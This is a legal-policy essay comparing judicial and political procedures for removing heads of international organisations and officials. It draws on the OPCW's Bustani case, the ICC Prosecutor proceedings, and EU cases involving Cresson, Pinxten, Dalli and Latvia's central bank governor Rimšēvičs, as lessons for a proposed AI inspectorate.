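# Removing the heads of international bodies: courts or member-state votes

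## Who can remove the head of an international body

The chief officer of an international organisation, often called a director-general or secretary-general, runs its staff and carries out the work that the member states have agreed on. Member states elect the heads of the United Nations' specialised agencies and of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Zahran, Fall and Roman-Morey (2009), in *Selection and Conditions of Service of Executive Heads in the United Nations*, found that most organisations give their head a term of four or five years. The rules for ending a term early differ far more. Some officials lose office only if a court or tribunal finds that a stated ground exists (judicial removal), while member states or their representatives can vote to dismiss others (political removal). Anyone designing an AI inspectorate, a proposed international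 body that would check whether states and companies keep an agreement on advanced AI, would have to choose between these methods or combine them.

Removal rules affect how officials behave even before anyone invokes them. Suppose the head of an inspectorate must decide whether to send a team to a site in a powerful member state, and a simple majority of members can dismiss her without giving a reason. If that state could plausibly gather the votes, she has to weigh the inspection against her job, and may delay the visit or soften the report. No vote takes place, and nobody outside learns of the pressure. A long period without dismissals is therefore poor evidence of independence, because it is equally consistent with an official who was never pressured and one who always gave in.

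In 2002, the member states of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) voted its head, José Bustani, out of office. The Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears employment disputes for many international organisations, ruled on his case in 2003. In *Judgment No. 2232*, the judges wrote that an unfettered power of dismissal would leave officials "vulnerable to pressures and to political change".

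An official whom nobody can dismiss may bully staff, waste money or favour one government, and the other members can only wait for the term to end. Even with a strict dismissal rule, states can still put pressure on an official whose term is renewable. The head of the OPCW serves four years and may serve four more, so states can replace the official after the first term. Members of the Executive Board of the European Central Bank (ECB) serve a single eight-year term, which the legal case note *A National Measure Annulled by the European Court of Justice* (2020) lists among the guarantees of their personal independence.

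### Five powers

Dismissal involves five powers: to accuse, to suspend, to find the facts, to decide, and to review the decision. A treaty can give each of them to a different body.

The powers to investigate, suspend and remove an official can be divided among several bodies, as in the proceedings against Karim Khan, Prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC). The *Q&A on the Disciplinary Proceedings Involving the ICC Prosecutor* (2026), by the International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH) and five other groups, describes the process. A third party reported misconduct allegations, which Khan denies, to the court's internal oversight body in May 2024. United Nations investigators later gathered the facts, and an ad hoc panel of three outside judicial experts advised on their legal meaning. The Bureau, a committee of 21 member states, suspended Khan in June 2026 and referred the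 case to the Assembly of States Parties, the body of all 125 members, which had the power to decide on removal.

Finding facts and reviewing decisions are the hardest powers to assign, because the bodies that do this for ordinary staff usually answer to the head of the organisation. Zahran and colleagues, inspectors in the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, recommended that whoever investigates an executive head should report directly to the governing body of member states. The ILO judges faced the same problem with appeals. OPCW staff normally had to appeal first to an internal Appeals Council, but the judges found it hard to imagine a dismissed Director-General appealing to a council set up under his own authority, with his successor making the final decision. They therefore allowed Bustani to appeal directly to them.

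### Four procedures

Sorting removal rules by who holds each power gives four procedures.

A court decides whether to remove the head, and governments have no vote. A body named in the treaty brings the accusation. The court hears the evidence and can order dismissal on the grounds listed. It may also be able to suspend the official in the meantime. If the court is the highest in its system, nobody reviews its decision.

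Member states decide whether to remove the head, and their governments hold all five powers or leave some of them unused. One or more members propose a motion, the rest consider whatever evidence they choose, and a large enough vote ends the appointment. The OPCW defended a version of this procedure before the ILO tribunal, arguing that Bustani's dismissal was a political decision that the tribunal had no competence to examine.

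States may also decide on removal subject to review by a tribunal. The vote runs in the same way and can take effect at once, but the official may then ask judges whether it was lawful. The OPCW came under this arrangement against its wishes, because the tribunal classed the ending of an official's appointment as an administrative decision "even if it is based on political considerations". The same arrangement applies to the governors of the euro area's national central banks, except that a single state makes the decision. Once national authorities dismiss a governor, the governor or the ECB's Governing Council has two months to challenge the decision before the Court of Justice, the European Union's highest court. This review is unusually strong because the Court can annul the national measure itself, as it did when Latvia barred its governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, from his duties. That power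 brings the arrangement close to removal by a court.

In a two-stage procedure, judges first work separately from the voting states to establish what happened and whether it meets the legal ground for removal. The states then decide whether to dismiss. If governments may set aside the judges' findings, the procedure becomes closer to a plain vote. The ICC arrangement only approximates this model, because the three experts in the Khan case did no fact-finding of their own and their advice did not bind the Bureau.

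### Grounds, votes and remedies

Removal for cause means that an official can lawfully be dismissed only on grounds listed in the governing law, such as serious misconduct or incapacity. Those grounds must be proved, which requires a standard of proof, meaning how sure the decision-maker must be of the facts before acting on them. Loss of confidence is the claim that members no longer trust the official, made without proof of a listed ground. An official accused of taking a bribe can produce bank records, but no such records can rebut a loss of confidence, because the vote is itself the evidence. Bustani told the tribunal that such a vague charge had to be supported by specific acts. The OPCW replied that lack of confidence was an exceptional circumstance that endangered the working of the organisation, and so a legitimate reason to end the contract. This argument has some merit, because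 an inspectorate whose members have stopped cooperating with its head may fail at its task even if the head has done nothing wrong.

The way votes are counted can decide whether a dismissal passes. An absolute majority is more than half of all members, so an abstention or absence has the same effect as a vote against. A majority of those present and voting counts only votes for and against. If 40 members of a 100-member organisation vote to dismiss, 15 vote against and 45 abstain, the motion wins 73% of the votes cast, enough even for a two-thirds threshold, but falls 11 votes short of an absolute majority. States that abstain to avoid offending either side can therefore block a dismissal that requires an absolute majority, but let it pass if only the votes cast are counted.

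Suspension temporarily bars an official from performing the duties of the office while a case is decided. FIDH notes that suspension at the ICC is not a sanction, and the suspended Prosecutor keeps salary and allowances. A one-year suspension takes up a quarter of a four-year term, so whoever wanted the official out of the way gets most of the benefit whatever the verdict. Latvia argued before the European Court of Justice that it had only removed Rimšēvičs temporarily, so the rule on dismissing governors did not apply. According to *A National Measure Annulled by the European Court of Justice*, the Court rejected the argument that the rule covers only a definitive break between a governor and the bank.

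An official who wins on review may be reinstated or receive compensation. Compensation repairs the harm to the official but does not return them to office. The tribunal set aside the vote against Bustani and awarded damages, but he had not asked for reinstatement and did not return. A government that badly wants a new inspector may accept damages paid out of the common budget. Zahran and colleagues also recommended that heads' contracts include a possible termination allowance, which would set part of that payment in advance.

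### Agents and trustees

The procedures reflect two theories of what a delegated office is for. On one view, the official is an agent to whom states hand over tasks they cannot conveniently do themselves. States cannot watch everything the official does, so they rely on the power to dismiss to keep the work in line with their wishes. Zahran and colleagues take this view, writing that the main task of executive heads is "to serve the political will of the member States", to whom they are fully accountable. If this view is right, loss of confidence is a good reason for dismissal, as it is for a government minister who loses parliament's support.

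On the other view, the official is a trustee, whom states choose because they want someone independent of them. Each state wants its rivals inspected, but will accept inspection itself only if it believes those rivals cannot steer the inspector. A power to dismiss the official at will would weaken that belief and make inspections less valuable to everyone, including the states that hold the power. Trustee theory therefore supports having a list of grounds for dismissal, and having someone other than the voting states judge whether those grounds exist.

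Treaties tend to make the head of an international body both independent of individual governments and answerable to the member states. Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Director-General takes no instructions from any government, and states must not try to influence the holder of the post. The same article makes the Director-General responsible to the two bodies in which those states sit, the Conference of the States Parties and the Executive Council. The Statute of the IAEA leans further towards control by member states. It places the Director General "under the authority of and subject to the control of" a Board of Governors made up of member states, but also bars instructions from any source outside the agency. The usual way to reconcile such clauses is to say that members may direct the official only by acting together. This rule stops protecting the official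 if one powerful government persuades the others to act for it, which is when protection matters most.

A head can also be an agent for some purposes and a trustee for others. Members have a fair claim to control the budget, but a much weaker one to control what an inspector reports finding in a factory. *Casenote*, a journal article on the Bustani judgment, similarly describes the chief officer's position as having a "dual aspect", with being an employee only one side of it.

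### What the treaties provide

The clauses below cover judges as well as chief officers, because treaty drafters wrote the most explicit protections for courts. They come from the Statute of the International Court of Justice (the UN's court for disputes between states), the European Convention on Human Rights, the statute of the European System of Central Banks, the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the ICC's Rome Statute, and the founding texts of the two inspectorates. The European Ombudsman investigates complaints about European Union institutions.

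| Office | Listed ground | Who decides | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, International Court of Justice | No longer fulfils the required conditions | The other judges, unanimously | Statute, Article 18 |
| Judge, European Court of Human Rights | No longer fulfils the required conditions | The other judges, by two-thirds | Convention, Article 23 |
| Member, ECB Executive Board | No longer fulfils the conditions for the duties, or serious misconduct | Court of Justice, on application by the Governing Council or the Executive Board | Central banks' statute, Article 11.4 |
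| European Ombudsman | No longer fulfils the conditions for the duties, or serious misconduct | Court of Justice, at the European Parliament's request | EU Treaty, Article 228 |
| ICC Prosecutor | Serious misconduct, serious breach of duty, or inability to do the job | Assembly of States Parties, by absolute majority in a secret ballot | Rome Statute, Article 46 |
| Director General, IAEA | None stated | Not stated | Statute, Article VII |
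| Director-General, OPCW | None stated | Not stated | Convention, Article VIII |

The International Court of Justice has 15 judges, and one can be removed only if the other 14 all agree. Judges may be reluctant to condemn a colleague, and under this rule a single reluctant judge can block a removal. The Rome Statute leaves the decision to governments, but they also need a listed ground. None of the five written removal clauses mentions loss of confidence. The two offices with no removal clause are those of the chief inspectors, whose findings can embarrass or endanger the governments that appoint them.

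### What silence leaves open

The founding texts of the two inspectorates, the IAEA and the OPCW, set out how to appoint the head but not how to remove one. At the IAEA, the Board appoints the Director General for four years with the approval of the General Conference, in which all members sit. At the OPCW, the Conference appoints the Director-General on the recommendation of the Executive Council.

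Bustani and the OPCW disagreed about what the treaty's silence on dismissal meant. Bustani argued that an organ has only the powers its treaty gives it. On his account, the Conference could appoint a Director-General and renew the appointment but not end it early, except for a criminal or quasi-criminal offence. The OPCW answered that the Chemical Weapons Convention did supply legal grounds for ending the appointment and that the Conference was competent to act. The text gives this some support, since it makes the Conference the principal organ and lets it decide any matter within the treaty's scope. The ILO Administrative Tribunal adopted neither position in full. It acknowledged the Conference's broad competence but did not accept that its discretion was unlimited. It accepted that grave misconduct might exceptionally justify dismissal after a proper hearing before an independent and impartial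 body. Under this approach, a treaty that is silent on dismissal allows something close to removal for cause, though the judgment decided only one complaint against one organisation.

The founding texts of the OPCW and the IAEA do not specify who can dismiss the head, if such a power exists. If removal mirrors appointment, the OPCW's Council must first recommend it, which takes two-thirds of all 41 members, or 28 votes. The Conference needs only two-thirds of those present and voting, so a proposal can fail in one body and pass in the other, as happened in 2002. The IAEA's Board normally acts by a simple majority of those present and voting, so a Director General there might have less protection than one at the OPCW, if the Board can dismiss at all. The IAEA Statute lets the Board make regulations on how staff "shall be appointed, remunerated, and dismissed", but another paragraph of the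 same article refers to "the Director General and the staff" as if they were separate. Neither founding text specifies who may suspend the head or who runs the inspections in the meantime.

A contract could fill some of these gaps. In July 2002, three months after the vote against Bustani, the Conference adopted new conditions for the post. OPCW's *Terms of Appointment of the Director-General* (2002) covers salary, housing and allowances, and lets the Director-General resign on six months' notice, but it has no clause on dismissal. The omission is unlikely to have been an oversight so soon after a dismissal. Members may have wanted to keep their options open while Bustani's complaint, filed six days earlier, was pending. Under OPCW's *Appointment of the Next Director-General* (2025), Sabrina Dallafior Matter serves from July 2026 to July 2030 on the same terms, as the Council has periodically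 adjusted them. Unless one of those adjustments added a dismissal clause, members who wanted to end her term early would have to agree on a procedure during the dispute, already knowing whom it would affect.

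## The case for removal by a court

A treaty that leaves removal to a court settles the procedure before anyone knows who will be accused. It also makes dismissal a legal question. Applying a ground such as serious misconduct requires establishing what the official did and deciding whether the treaty's wording covers it. Judges routinely do both. Delegates at a conference of member states could do so too, but they vote on instructions from their governments, which may care more about a trade deal or an unwelcome inspection than about the evidence.

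Judges also have to give reasons, including which allegations they accepted and which they rejected, and outsiders can check their reasoning. Governments that vote by secret ballot don't have to explain their votes, so a dismissed official may never learn which allegation led to the dismissal, and their successor has to guess what to avoid.

Giving only courts the power of removal may help most in disputes that never reach a courtroom. A government that can gather the votes to dismiss the head of an inspectorate can threaten her with dismissal to prevent an unwelcome inspection. If only a court can remove her, the government has to prove misconduct, and ordering an inspection is not misconduct. Both sides know this, so the threat has little effect. According to *A National Measure Annulled by the European Court of Justice*, the Court reasoned similarly about Latvia's central bank governor,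 calling direct access to its judges "one of the main guarantees" that governors work independently of the states that appoint them.

This reasoning assumes that governments cannot pressure the judges instead and have no easier way to get rid of the official. Experience in the European Union casts doubt on the second assumption.

### Who accuses and who decides in the European Union

The Court of Justice decides every case in the table below. The Commission is the EU's executive, and the Council brings together ministers of the member states. The Court of Auditors checks the EU's spending and is not a judicial body. The European Chief Prosecutor leads an office that prosecutes crimes against the EU budget.

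| Office | Who may apply to the Court | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the Commission | The Council, by simple majority, or the Commission | No longer fulfils the conditions for the duties, or serious misconduct |
| European Ombudsman | The European Parliament | No longer fulfils the conditions for the duties, or serious misconduct |
| Member of the Court of Auditors | The Court of Auditors | No longer fulfils the required conditions or meets the obligations of office |
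| European Chief Prosecutor | The Parliament, the Council or the Commission | No longer able to perform the duties, or serious misconduct |

Article 247 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2012) governs the removal of commissioners. Under Article 245, a commissioner who breaches the obligations of office may lose pension rights instead of the post, and member states must not try to influence commissioners in their work. Article 228 covers the Ombudsman, Article 286 covers the auditors, and Article 14 of *Council Regulation (EU) 2017/1939* (2017) covers the Chief Prosecutor.

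Under all these clauses, the accuser has to convince someone else. Fourteen of the 27 governments, acting through the Council, can take a commissioner to court but cannot dismiss one. A single government cannot start the case, and The Irish Times' *Removing a commissioner* points out that this applies even to the government that nominated the commissioner.

Some bodies make it much harder than others to bring a case. A request to dismiss the Ombudsman needs the support of one-tenth of the Parliament's members, according to CVCE (1997), a research centre on European integration. The auditors have set themselves a much higher threshold, which the Court of Justice quotes in *European Court of Auditors v Karel Pinxten* (2021). A majority of them must first find the information serious enough for a preliminary report. The accused member then replies in writing and in person. Finally, four-fifths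 of the members must vote by secret ballot to refer the case, and the accused does not vote. If 26 auditors are eligible to vote, six can block the referral by voting no or staying away. No other institution may apply, so those six can prevent the case from reaching court however strong the evidence is.

Auditors serve six years and the Ombudsman serves one parliamentary term. Both can then seek reappointment, which exposes them to the pressure that comes with any renewable term. The Chief Prosecutor serves a single seven-year term. A Council of the EU draft of the prosecutor's regulation describes strict accountability as "a complement to the independence" of the office, and gives this as the reason any of three institutions can ask the Court to remove the prosecutor.

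None of the clauses provides for suspending the official while the case is pending, although the Court has a general power to order interim measures. The official also cannot appeal. Pinxten complained about this, but the Court held that the lack of an appeal did not infringe his right to judicial protection, according to *CJEU Case C-130/19/ Judgment* (2021), a summary by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA).

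### What the Court did with Cresson and Pinxten

Edith Cresson, a former French prime minister, became a commissioner in January 1995 and wanted to appoint a close acquaintance, a dental surgeon named Berthelot, as her personal adviser. At 66 he was too old to join her private office, which also had no vacancy for an adviser. The administration hired him as a visiting scientist instead, and he worked only for her. His appointment lasted two and a half years, six months longer than the rules allowed. The whole Commission resigned in March 1999 amid a wider scandal over fraud and mismanagement, and Cresson left office that September. The Commission did not take her to court until July 2004, a month after a Belgian court had closed a criminal investigation into the appointment.

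The Court's press release, *The Court declares that Mrs Edith Cresson acted in breach* (2006), describes the judgment as its first under this treaty provision. The judges held that commissioners must behave beyond reproach, but that only a breach "of a certain gravity" counts. They found that Berthelot's appointment was serious enough, because Cresson had asked for it after officials told her he could not join her office. They rejected a second allegation, about contracts offered to another acquaintance, because the evidence did not support it. The Belgian decision did not bind them, since the criminal court had answered a different question. They imposed no penalty, holding that the finding itself was a sufficient penalty. EUbusiness' *French ex-PM guilty of favouritism, but escapes penalty* reports that the judges had faced calls to halve her monthly pension of €3,700.

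The Court of Justice found that Karel Pinxten, a member of the Court of Auditors from 2006 to 2018, had taken part in the governing body of a political party without declaring it and had spent the Court of Auditors' money on activities unrelated to his duties. He had also let other people use the fuel card for his official car to fill their own cars. While leading the chamber that audited the service run by the EU's foreign policy chief, he had offered to rent her a flat in Brussels. OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, put the expenses wrongly charged to the Court of Auditors at €472,869.

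The judges' handling of one failed accusation is good evidence for the judicial model. The auditors alleged that Pinxten was behind false insurance claims for car accidents. Their case rested on his driver, who first told OLAF that he did not think Pinxten had asked him to file the report, then that he was inclined to think so, and in a third interview that he was sure. The judges saw no reason to believe only the latest version, particularly as another employee described false claims as a regular practice among the drivers. A yes-or-no vote on Pinxten's dismissal would not have separated this charge from the well-founded ones.

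The Court of Justice took away two-thirds of Karel Pinxten's pension. It held against him that he had broken the rules deliberately and repeatedly, had often tried to hide it, and had enriched himself at the expense of a body meant to set an example in handling money. In his favour, it noted his 12 years of work, whose quality nobody had questioned, and the institution's own vague rules and poor monitoring. The Court of Auditors separately ordered him to repay €153,407. EU Law Analysis (2025) reports that the General Court, a lower court, annulled part of that order in September 2024, but Agence Europe's *Court of Auditors decision requiring Karel Pinxten to repay €153,000* describes the order as largely upheld.

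Neither judgment removed anyone from office, because both officials had already left. The two cases therefore show how carefully judges sort allegations, but they offer little evidence on whether judges can remove a wrongdoer in time. Pinxten first heard of the allegations in July 2016, served out the remaining 21 months of his term, and lost in court in September 2021. The court stage alone took 31 months, or about two-thirds of a four-year term. A case against a sitting official might well move faster, since the Court decided the Latvian governor's case in under a year, but an inspectorate could not count on that.

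### Dalli and the political route

John Dalli, the Maltese commissioner for health, left office one day after the evidence against him arrived. The tobacco company Swedish Match had complained to the Commission in May 2012, and OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, investigated. According to Costa (2015), Dalli was accused of soliciting €60 million in return for influencing tobacco legislation. OLAF found no conclusive evidence that he had taken part in any request for money, but it found some evidence that he knew a Maltese entrepreneur was using his name to seek it.

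Its report reached the Commission on 15 October 2012. The next day the Commission's President, José Manuel Barroso, met Dalli and, by Costa's account, showed him two press releases. One announced that Dalli had resigned voluntarily, the other that Barroso had asked him to go. Barroso showed him the covering letter but not the report, which he said was confidential. Dalli asked for 24 hours to consult a lawyer, got 30 minutes, and chose to resign.

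Barroso could press Dalli to resign because Article 17(6) of the Treaty on European Union says a commissioner "shall resign if the President so requests". The clause requires neither grounds nor a hearing. Dalli argued in court that only the Court of Justice could end his term, after an application by the Council or the Commission, according to vLex's *Dalli turns to court*. The General Court never ruled on that argument. In May 2015 it held that he had resigned voluntarily, so there was no decision to annul. Agence Europe's *Court rules Dalli resigned voluntarily* explains that the judges did not consider increasingly insistent pressure to go a formal request.

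Dalli lost his appeal in 2016 and then sued for damages over the conduct of OLAF and the Commission. In *Dalli v Commission* (2019), the General Court acknowledged that its first judgment had not examined the alleged misconduct, and agreed to hear the new claim. It then dismissed the claim, and the Court of Justice upheld the dismissal in *The Court confirms the dismissal of the action* (2021). In more than eight years of litigation, neither court ruled on whether a President may force out a commissioner suspected of misconduct without using Article 247.

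Costa calls Dalli's exit a classic case of constructive dismissal, the employment law term for pushing someone into resigning. Cotter and Butler (2024), in *The President of the European Commission and the Power to Request*, argue that the President's power is in practice inseparable from the court procedure, and that the President is free to compel a resignation except in highly exceptional circumstances. That seems right, because a President who can force a resignation in an afternoon has little reason to spend years proving misconduct to judges, and the commissioner then loses the protection that Article 247 appears to give.

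The European Parliament can remove the Commission only as a whole, by a two-thirds vote, so all the members can lose their jobs over one member's scandal. Demanding that member's resignation, without going to court, avoids this problem, which an organisation with a single head doesn't have. If the founders of such an organisation want a court to decide on removal, they should not let anyone demand the head's resignation, and they should give a head who resigns under pressure a way to challenge it.

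### Removal by fellow judges

Judges also need protection from governments, and treaty drafters have often provided it by leaving removal to the other members of the judge's court. The other judges must agree unanimously to remove a colleague at the International Court of Justice, and two-thirds of them must agree at the European Court of Human Rights. Under Article 6 of the Statute of the Court of Justice of the European Union, a judge can be removed only if the other judges and the advocates general, who advise the court, agree unanimously. Kochenov and Butler argue that member states bypassed these protections after Brexit by ending a sitting advocate general's mandate early.

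Removing a judge is much harder under a unanimity rule than under a two-thirds rule. Suppose the evidence against a judge is so clear that each colleague is 95% likely to vote for removal, independently of the others. At the International Court of Justice, where all 14 other judges must agree, the chance of removal is 0.95 to the power of 14, or about 49%. At the European Court of Human Rights, where 30 of the other 45 judges are enough, removal is practically certain. Real judges discuss a case before they vote, which makes agreement more likely than in this example.

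No judge of the International Court of Justice is known to have lost office in this way. Few judges may ever have given cause for removal. The unanimity rule may also have discouraged colleagues from trying, or they may have disliked judging one of their own. Outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is right, because complaints between colleagues rarely become public.

The Pinxten case gives a rare view of how a comparable body handled a member's misconduct. The Court of Justice found that the administration must have known about Pinxten's systematic misuse of drivers throughout both his terms, yet never raised it with him. The institution also approved trips whose stated purpose was plainly improper, and his colleagues elected him dean of his chamber in 2011. They did eventually vote to refer him to the Court in November 2018, but by then an outside investigator had reported and he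 had been gone for seven months. One case from an audit body cannot explain the record of a world court, but it makes good conduct look less likely to be the whole explanation. It also suggests that someone outside the institution should be able to bring the accusation.

### The objection that courts protect wrongdoers

The Cresson judgment drew this objection at once. JURIST's *EU court finds former France PM breached obligations while European Commissioner* (2006) reports criticism that the EU tolerated abuse of power. Taylor's report on the judgment quotes the Dutch Liberal politician Jan Mulder, who found it "incomprehensible" that the Court had not touched Cresson's pension. She had used public money as a commissioner to employ a friend, yet seven years after leaving office she kept her full pension.

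The Court answered that a public finding of breach is itself a penalty. This is not very persuasive, at least as a deterrent to someone who has already retired from politics. Costa gives a better answer in his discussion of Dalli. He argues that even if the evidence of corruption had been sufficient, a procedure that denied the accused a lawyer and a sight of the report would still have been wrong. Nobody knows which officials are guilty until someone has tested the evidence, so a safeguard for the innocent has to cover the guilty too while the case is open.

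Pinxten's lost pension is also evidence against the idea that judges are lenient with senior officials. A removal clause does not stop other authorities from acting, either. The Court of Auditors lifted his immunity so that prosecutors in Luxembourg could pursue him, and the Court of Justice refused to wait for their case to finish.

Judges can also be stricter than the institution concerned. The Court of Auditors refused to let its staff give evidence to EU prosecutors investigating alleged irregularities in the appointment of one of its officials. The General Court ruled against it on 10 June 2026, according to eucrim's *General Court Rules on EPPO Investigative Powers vis-à-vis European Court of Auditors* (2026). Hong's *Court rejects EU auditors bid to shield officials from interviews* notes that the ruling cleared the way for 12 officials to testify but did not settle a separate dispute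 over the immunity of those under investigation.

The objection still has some merit where conduct is bad but falls short of the legal ground for removal. Under the test in Cresson, an official whose lapses lack "a certain gravity" stays in office, even if most governments want her removed. Supporters of judicial removal can accept that result, because the same threshold stops a government from passing off a policy dispute as misconduct.

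## The Latvian central bank governor before the Court of Justice

Edith Cresson and Karel Pinxten had both left office before the Court of Justice ruled on their conduct. Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the governor of Latvia's central bank, had almost ten months of his term left when the Court ruled on 26 February 2019, and its judgment let him return to work. Two Latvian courts have since found him guilty of bribery offences, which he denies. His case is a hard test of judicial protection because the Court protected an official who, on those courts' findings, was corrupt.

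### An arrest in Riga

In October 2013 Latvia's parliament reappointed Rimšēvičs for six years, until 21 December 2019. Because Latvia uses the euro, the job came with a seat on the Governing Council of the ECB, which sets monetary policy for the euro area and has the final say on banking licences. *El Tribunal de Justicia anula la suspensión temporal del Gobernador* (Vosa, 2020), a Spanish journal article on the case, starts from this double role, which meant that barring the governor from his job also deprived an EU body of a member.

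According to the *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott delivered on 19 December 2018*, Latvia's anti-corruption office opened an investigation on 15 February 2018, arrested Rimšēvičs two days later and released him on 19 February against a surety. That same day, the office's deputy head of investigations named him as a suspect and barred him from performing his duties as governor. He also had to stay away from certain people and get permission before leaving the country.

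The office suspected him of taking at least €100,000 from a board member of Trasta Komercbanka in return for helping the bank in its dealings with Latvia's financial regulator. The ECB had withdrawn Trasta's licence in 2016, and the bank's shareholders were challenging that decision in the EU courts.

Two men connected with the bank had made the accusation. LA.LV's *Apgabaltiesa negroza pirmās instances spriedumu bijušā Latvijas Bankas prezidenta Rimšēviča* reports that, according to the prosecutor, both were treated as bribe-givers in the case but escaped criminal liability because they had come forward voluntarily. Rimšēvičs told the Court, according to Courthouse News, that the authorities had closed a criminal investigation into an accuser in exchange for the accusation. Prosecutors often need such deals in bribery cases because only the people involved may know about the payment. But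 the deals also give the accuser a motive to lie, so a court will want other evidence.

Rimšēvičs challenged the ban on performing his duties and the travel restriction in Riga, and a judge dismissed his complaint on 27 February. Kokott found no sign that the judge had examined whether the accusation was true. The review covered only whether the restrictions suited the alleged offence and the needs of the investigation. An official of the executive had therefore barred a member of the ECB's main decision-making body from his duties without any court testing the evidence.

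### Article 14.2 and its first use

Article 14.2 of the statute of the European System of Central Banks, which is part of the EU treaties, requires a governor's term to last at least five years. It allows a state to remove a governor only if the governor no longer meets the conditions for the duties or has committed serious misconduct, the same two grounds that apply to the ECB's Executive Board. A claimant must go to court within two months of the decision's publication, of being notified of it, or of learning of it.

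The Governing Council's own right to sue matters if a government has frightened the governor into silence, or if the governor would rather leave quietly than fight. In this case, Rimšēvičs sued on 16 March 2018 and the ECB sued on 3 April.

Latvian law appeared to protect the governor even more strongly. Only parliament could dismiss him, and for serious misconduct it had to wait until a criminal conviction had taken effect. But the law did not stop another authority, such as the anti-corruption office, from barring him from his duties within a day, without waiting for a conviction. It also mentioned an appeal to the Court of Justice only against a decision of parliament.

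The provision had been in the treaties since 1993, but nobody had used it before. The judges had to decide whether a temporary ban fell under it, how much evidence a state must produce, and what they could do if the evidence was missing.

### The interim order

The ban left Latvia without a vote at ECB policy meetings, as Reuters' *Latvia violated EU law in removing ECB policymaker, court rules* notes. A governor who cannot attend for a long period may appoint an alternate, but the Latvian measures also prevented Rimšēvičs from appointing one. The ECB asked the Court for a fast-track procedure and interim measures.

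On 20 July 2018, five months after the ban, the Court's Vice-President ordered Latvia to let Rimšēvičs name an alternate and rejected the rest of the request. According to *A National Measure Annulled by the European Court of Justice*, a case note by the law professor René Smits, the order relied on the Governing Council's need for a quorum and for members from across the euro area. A long absence would cause "serious and irreparable damage to the ECB". The order protected the institution while leaving Rimšēvičs out of office, which was a sensible compromise for a council with many members. An organisation with a single head would need someone already designated to take over.

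Latvia was slow to carry out even this narrow order. Prosecutors amended the restrictions on 25 July, and Rimšēvičs complained about the new version. On 22 August a Riga judge partly agreed with him, finding the terms too contradictory to enforce. Prosecutors issued a corrected version on 28 August, 39 days after the Court's order.

### Why a temporary ban counted

Latvia argued that it had not relieved Rimšēvičs from office. It said that he was still governor, that only parliament could end his appointment, and that the anti-corruption office had merely kept him away from the bank to protect its investigation. It added that the vice-governor, who had the same legal guarantees of independence, could run the bank in the meantime. But a week after the ban, Latvia's Prime Minister told the media that Rimšēvičs was not currently the governor, according to the case record on Lexploria, a legal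 database.

The wording of Article 14.2 did not settle the point. Kokott conceded that the French and Latvian versions suggest an end to the governor's duties. But she argued that a measure should be judged by its effect, whatever national law calls it, because otherwise a state could avoid review by choosing a different label.

The judges reached the same result by considering the provision's purpose, which is to protect central banks from political pressure. Latvia had said it might lift the ban depending on how the governor behaved. That gives a suspended governor who hopes to return a reason to please the people who suspended him. The judges added that a state could impose one temporary measure after another and never face review.

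They also considered how long the restrictions could last. Latvian law allowed up to 22 months. Counted from 19 February 2018, that period would have ended on 19 December 2019, two days before the governor's term ended. The ban, which Latvia called temporary, could therefore have covered almost all of his remaining term.

Latvia also objected that review in Luxembourg would interfere with a criminal case and in effect make governors immune from prosecution. The judges answered that the investigation could go on whatever they decided, because they were ruling only on whether the governor could work in the meantime. Kokott went further and doubted that protecting governors would often conflict with investigating them. She reasoned that if a state cannot show misconduct, it can probably investigate without removing the governor. This oversimplifies, because investigators may need to keep a suspect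 away from files and witnesses early on, when their evidence is still thin. The judges allowed for this by accepting that a state may have to suspend a governor to prevent obstruction.

### Annulment or a mere declaration

Annulment would end the ban on the day of the judgment and allow Rimšēvičs to return to office. A declaration would establish only that Latvia had broken EU law, leaving Latvia to lift the ban itself. The EU courts regularly annul acts of EU institutions, but they had never annulled an act of a national authority. Both claimants had asked only for a declaration.

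Kokott advised the judges against annulling the decision. The presidents of the national central banks had drafted the statute in English, and their text said only that a decision "may be referred to the Court of Justice". The drafters added the two-month limit and the list of legal grounds at the last minute, apparently borrowing them from the treaty article on annulment, but she found no record that anyone had discussed annulment. She thought annulling a national act intruded so seriously on a state's powers that the treaties would have to provide for it expressly. She also foresaw practical difficulties if a parliament or a national court had made the decision, since the Court would have to work out which national body to treat as the defendant.

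The judges drew the opposite conclusion from the borrowed wording. Article 14.2 lets a person challenge a decision addressed to them, within two months and on the same legal grounds as in an annulment action, so the judges treated the challenge as an annulment action. They acknowledged that this departed from the usual division between national and EU courts. They explained that the central bank system is "a novel legal construct" in which national and EU institutions work as one, with governors who belong to both. National authorities would have had to enforce a declaration, and Article 14.2 exists to protect governors from those same authorities.

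Costa (2019) called the Court's ruling rather unexpected, while Reuters called it widely expected. Both descriptions can be right, because after Kokott's opinion most observers could foresee that Latvia would lose, but not that the Court itself would cancel the ban.

Jürgen Bast, a law professor writing on Verfassungsblog (2019), called the Court's choice of annulment "far from obvious". According to Smits, Bast also feared that a national court might cite the EU court's annulment of a national act as a reason to declare an EU act void. The ECB's own lawyer, Daniel Sarmiento, wrote on Verfassungsblog (2019) that the judges had produced an effect "unparalleled in international law and EU law itself". He added that the power to annul came from their interpretation, because the text does not mention annulment.

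Smits welcomed the judgment, mainly because annulment works faster. He thought Bast's fear was exaggerated, since a national court determined to defy the Court of Justice would find another argument. He expected few similar rulings within EU law because he knew of no other treaty provision that lets someone challenge a national measure directly before the Court. Alicia Hinarejos, in *The Court of Justice annuls a national measure directly*, also attributed the outcome to the unusual structure of the central bank system, though according to Smits she did not rule out an extension.

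Kokott's argument about the text is stronger, because a drafter who wanted an international court to cancel national decisions would normally have said so. But the judges are more persuasive about purpose, and Latvia's handling of the interim order supports them. It took 39 days and a defeat in a Riga court before the governor could name an alternate, so acting on a declaration that he should have his job back might have taken a good part of the ten months he had left. The drafters of a new treaty can avoid this dispute by stating in the removal clause that the court may annul a suspension or dismissal.

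### How much evidence a state needs

The ECB argued that a state should normally wait until an independent court had convicted the governor. It accepted exceptions, such as when the evidence was established or undisputed. Kokott also preferred a court judgment, but she recognised that a trial could take years, during which a corrupt governor would keep voting and reading confidential papers. Without a judgment, she wanted evidence precise and consistent enough to give the Court a "firm conviction" that the alleged acts had happened.

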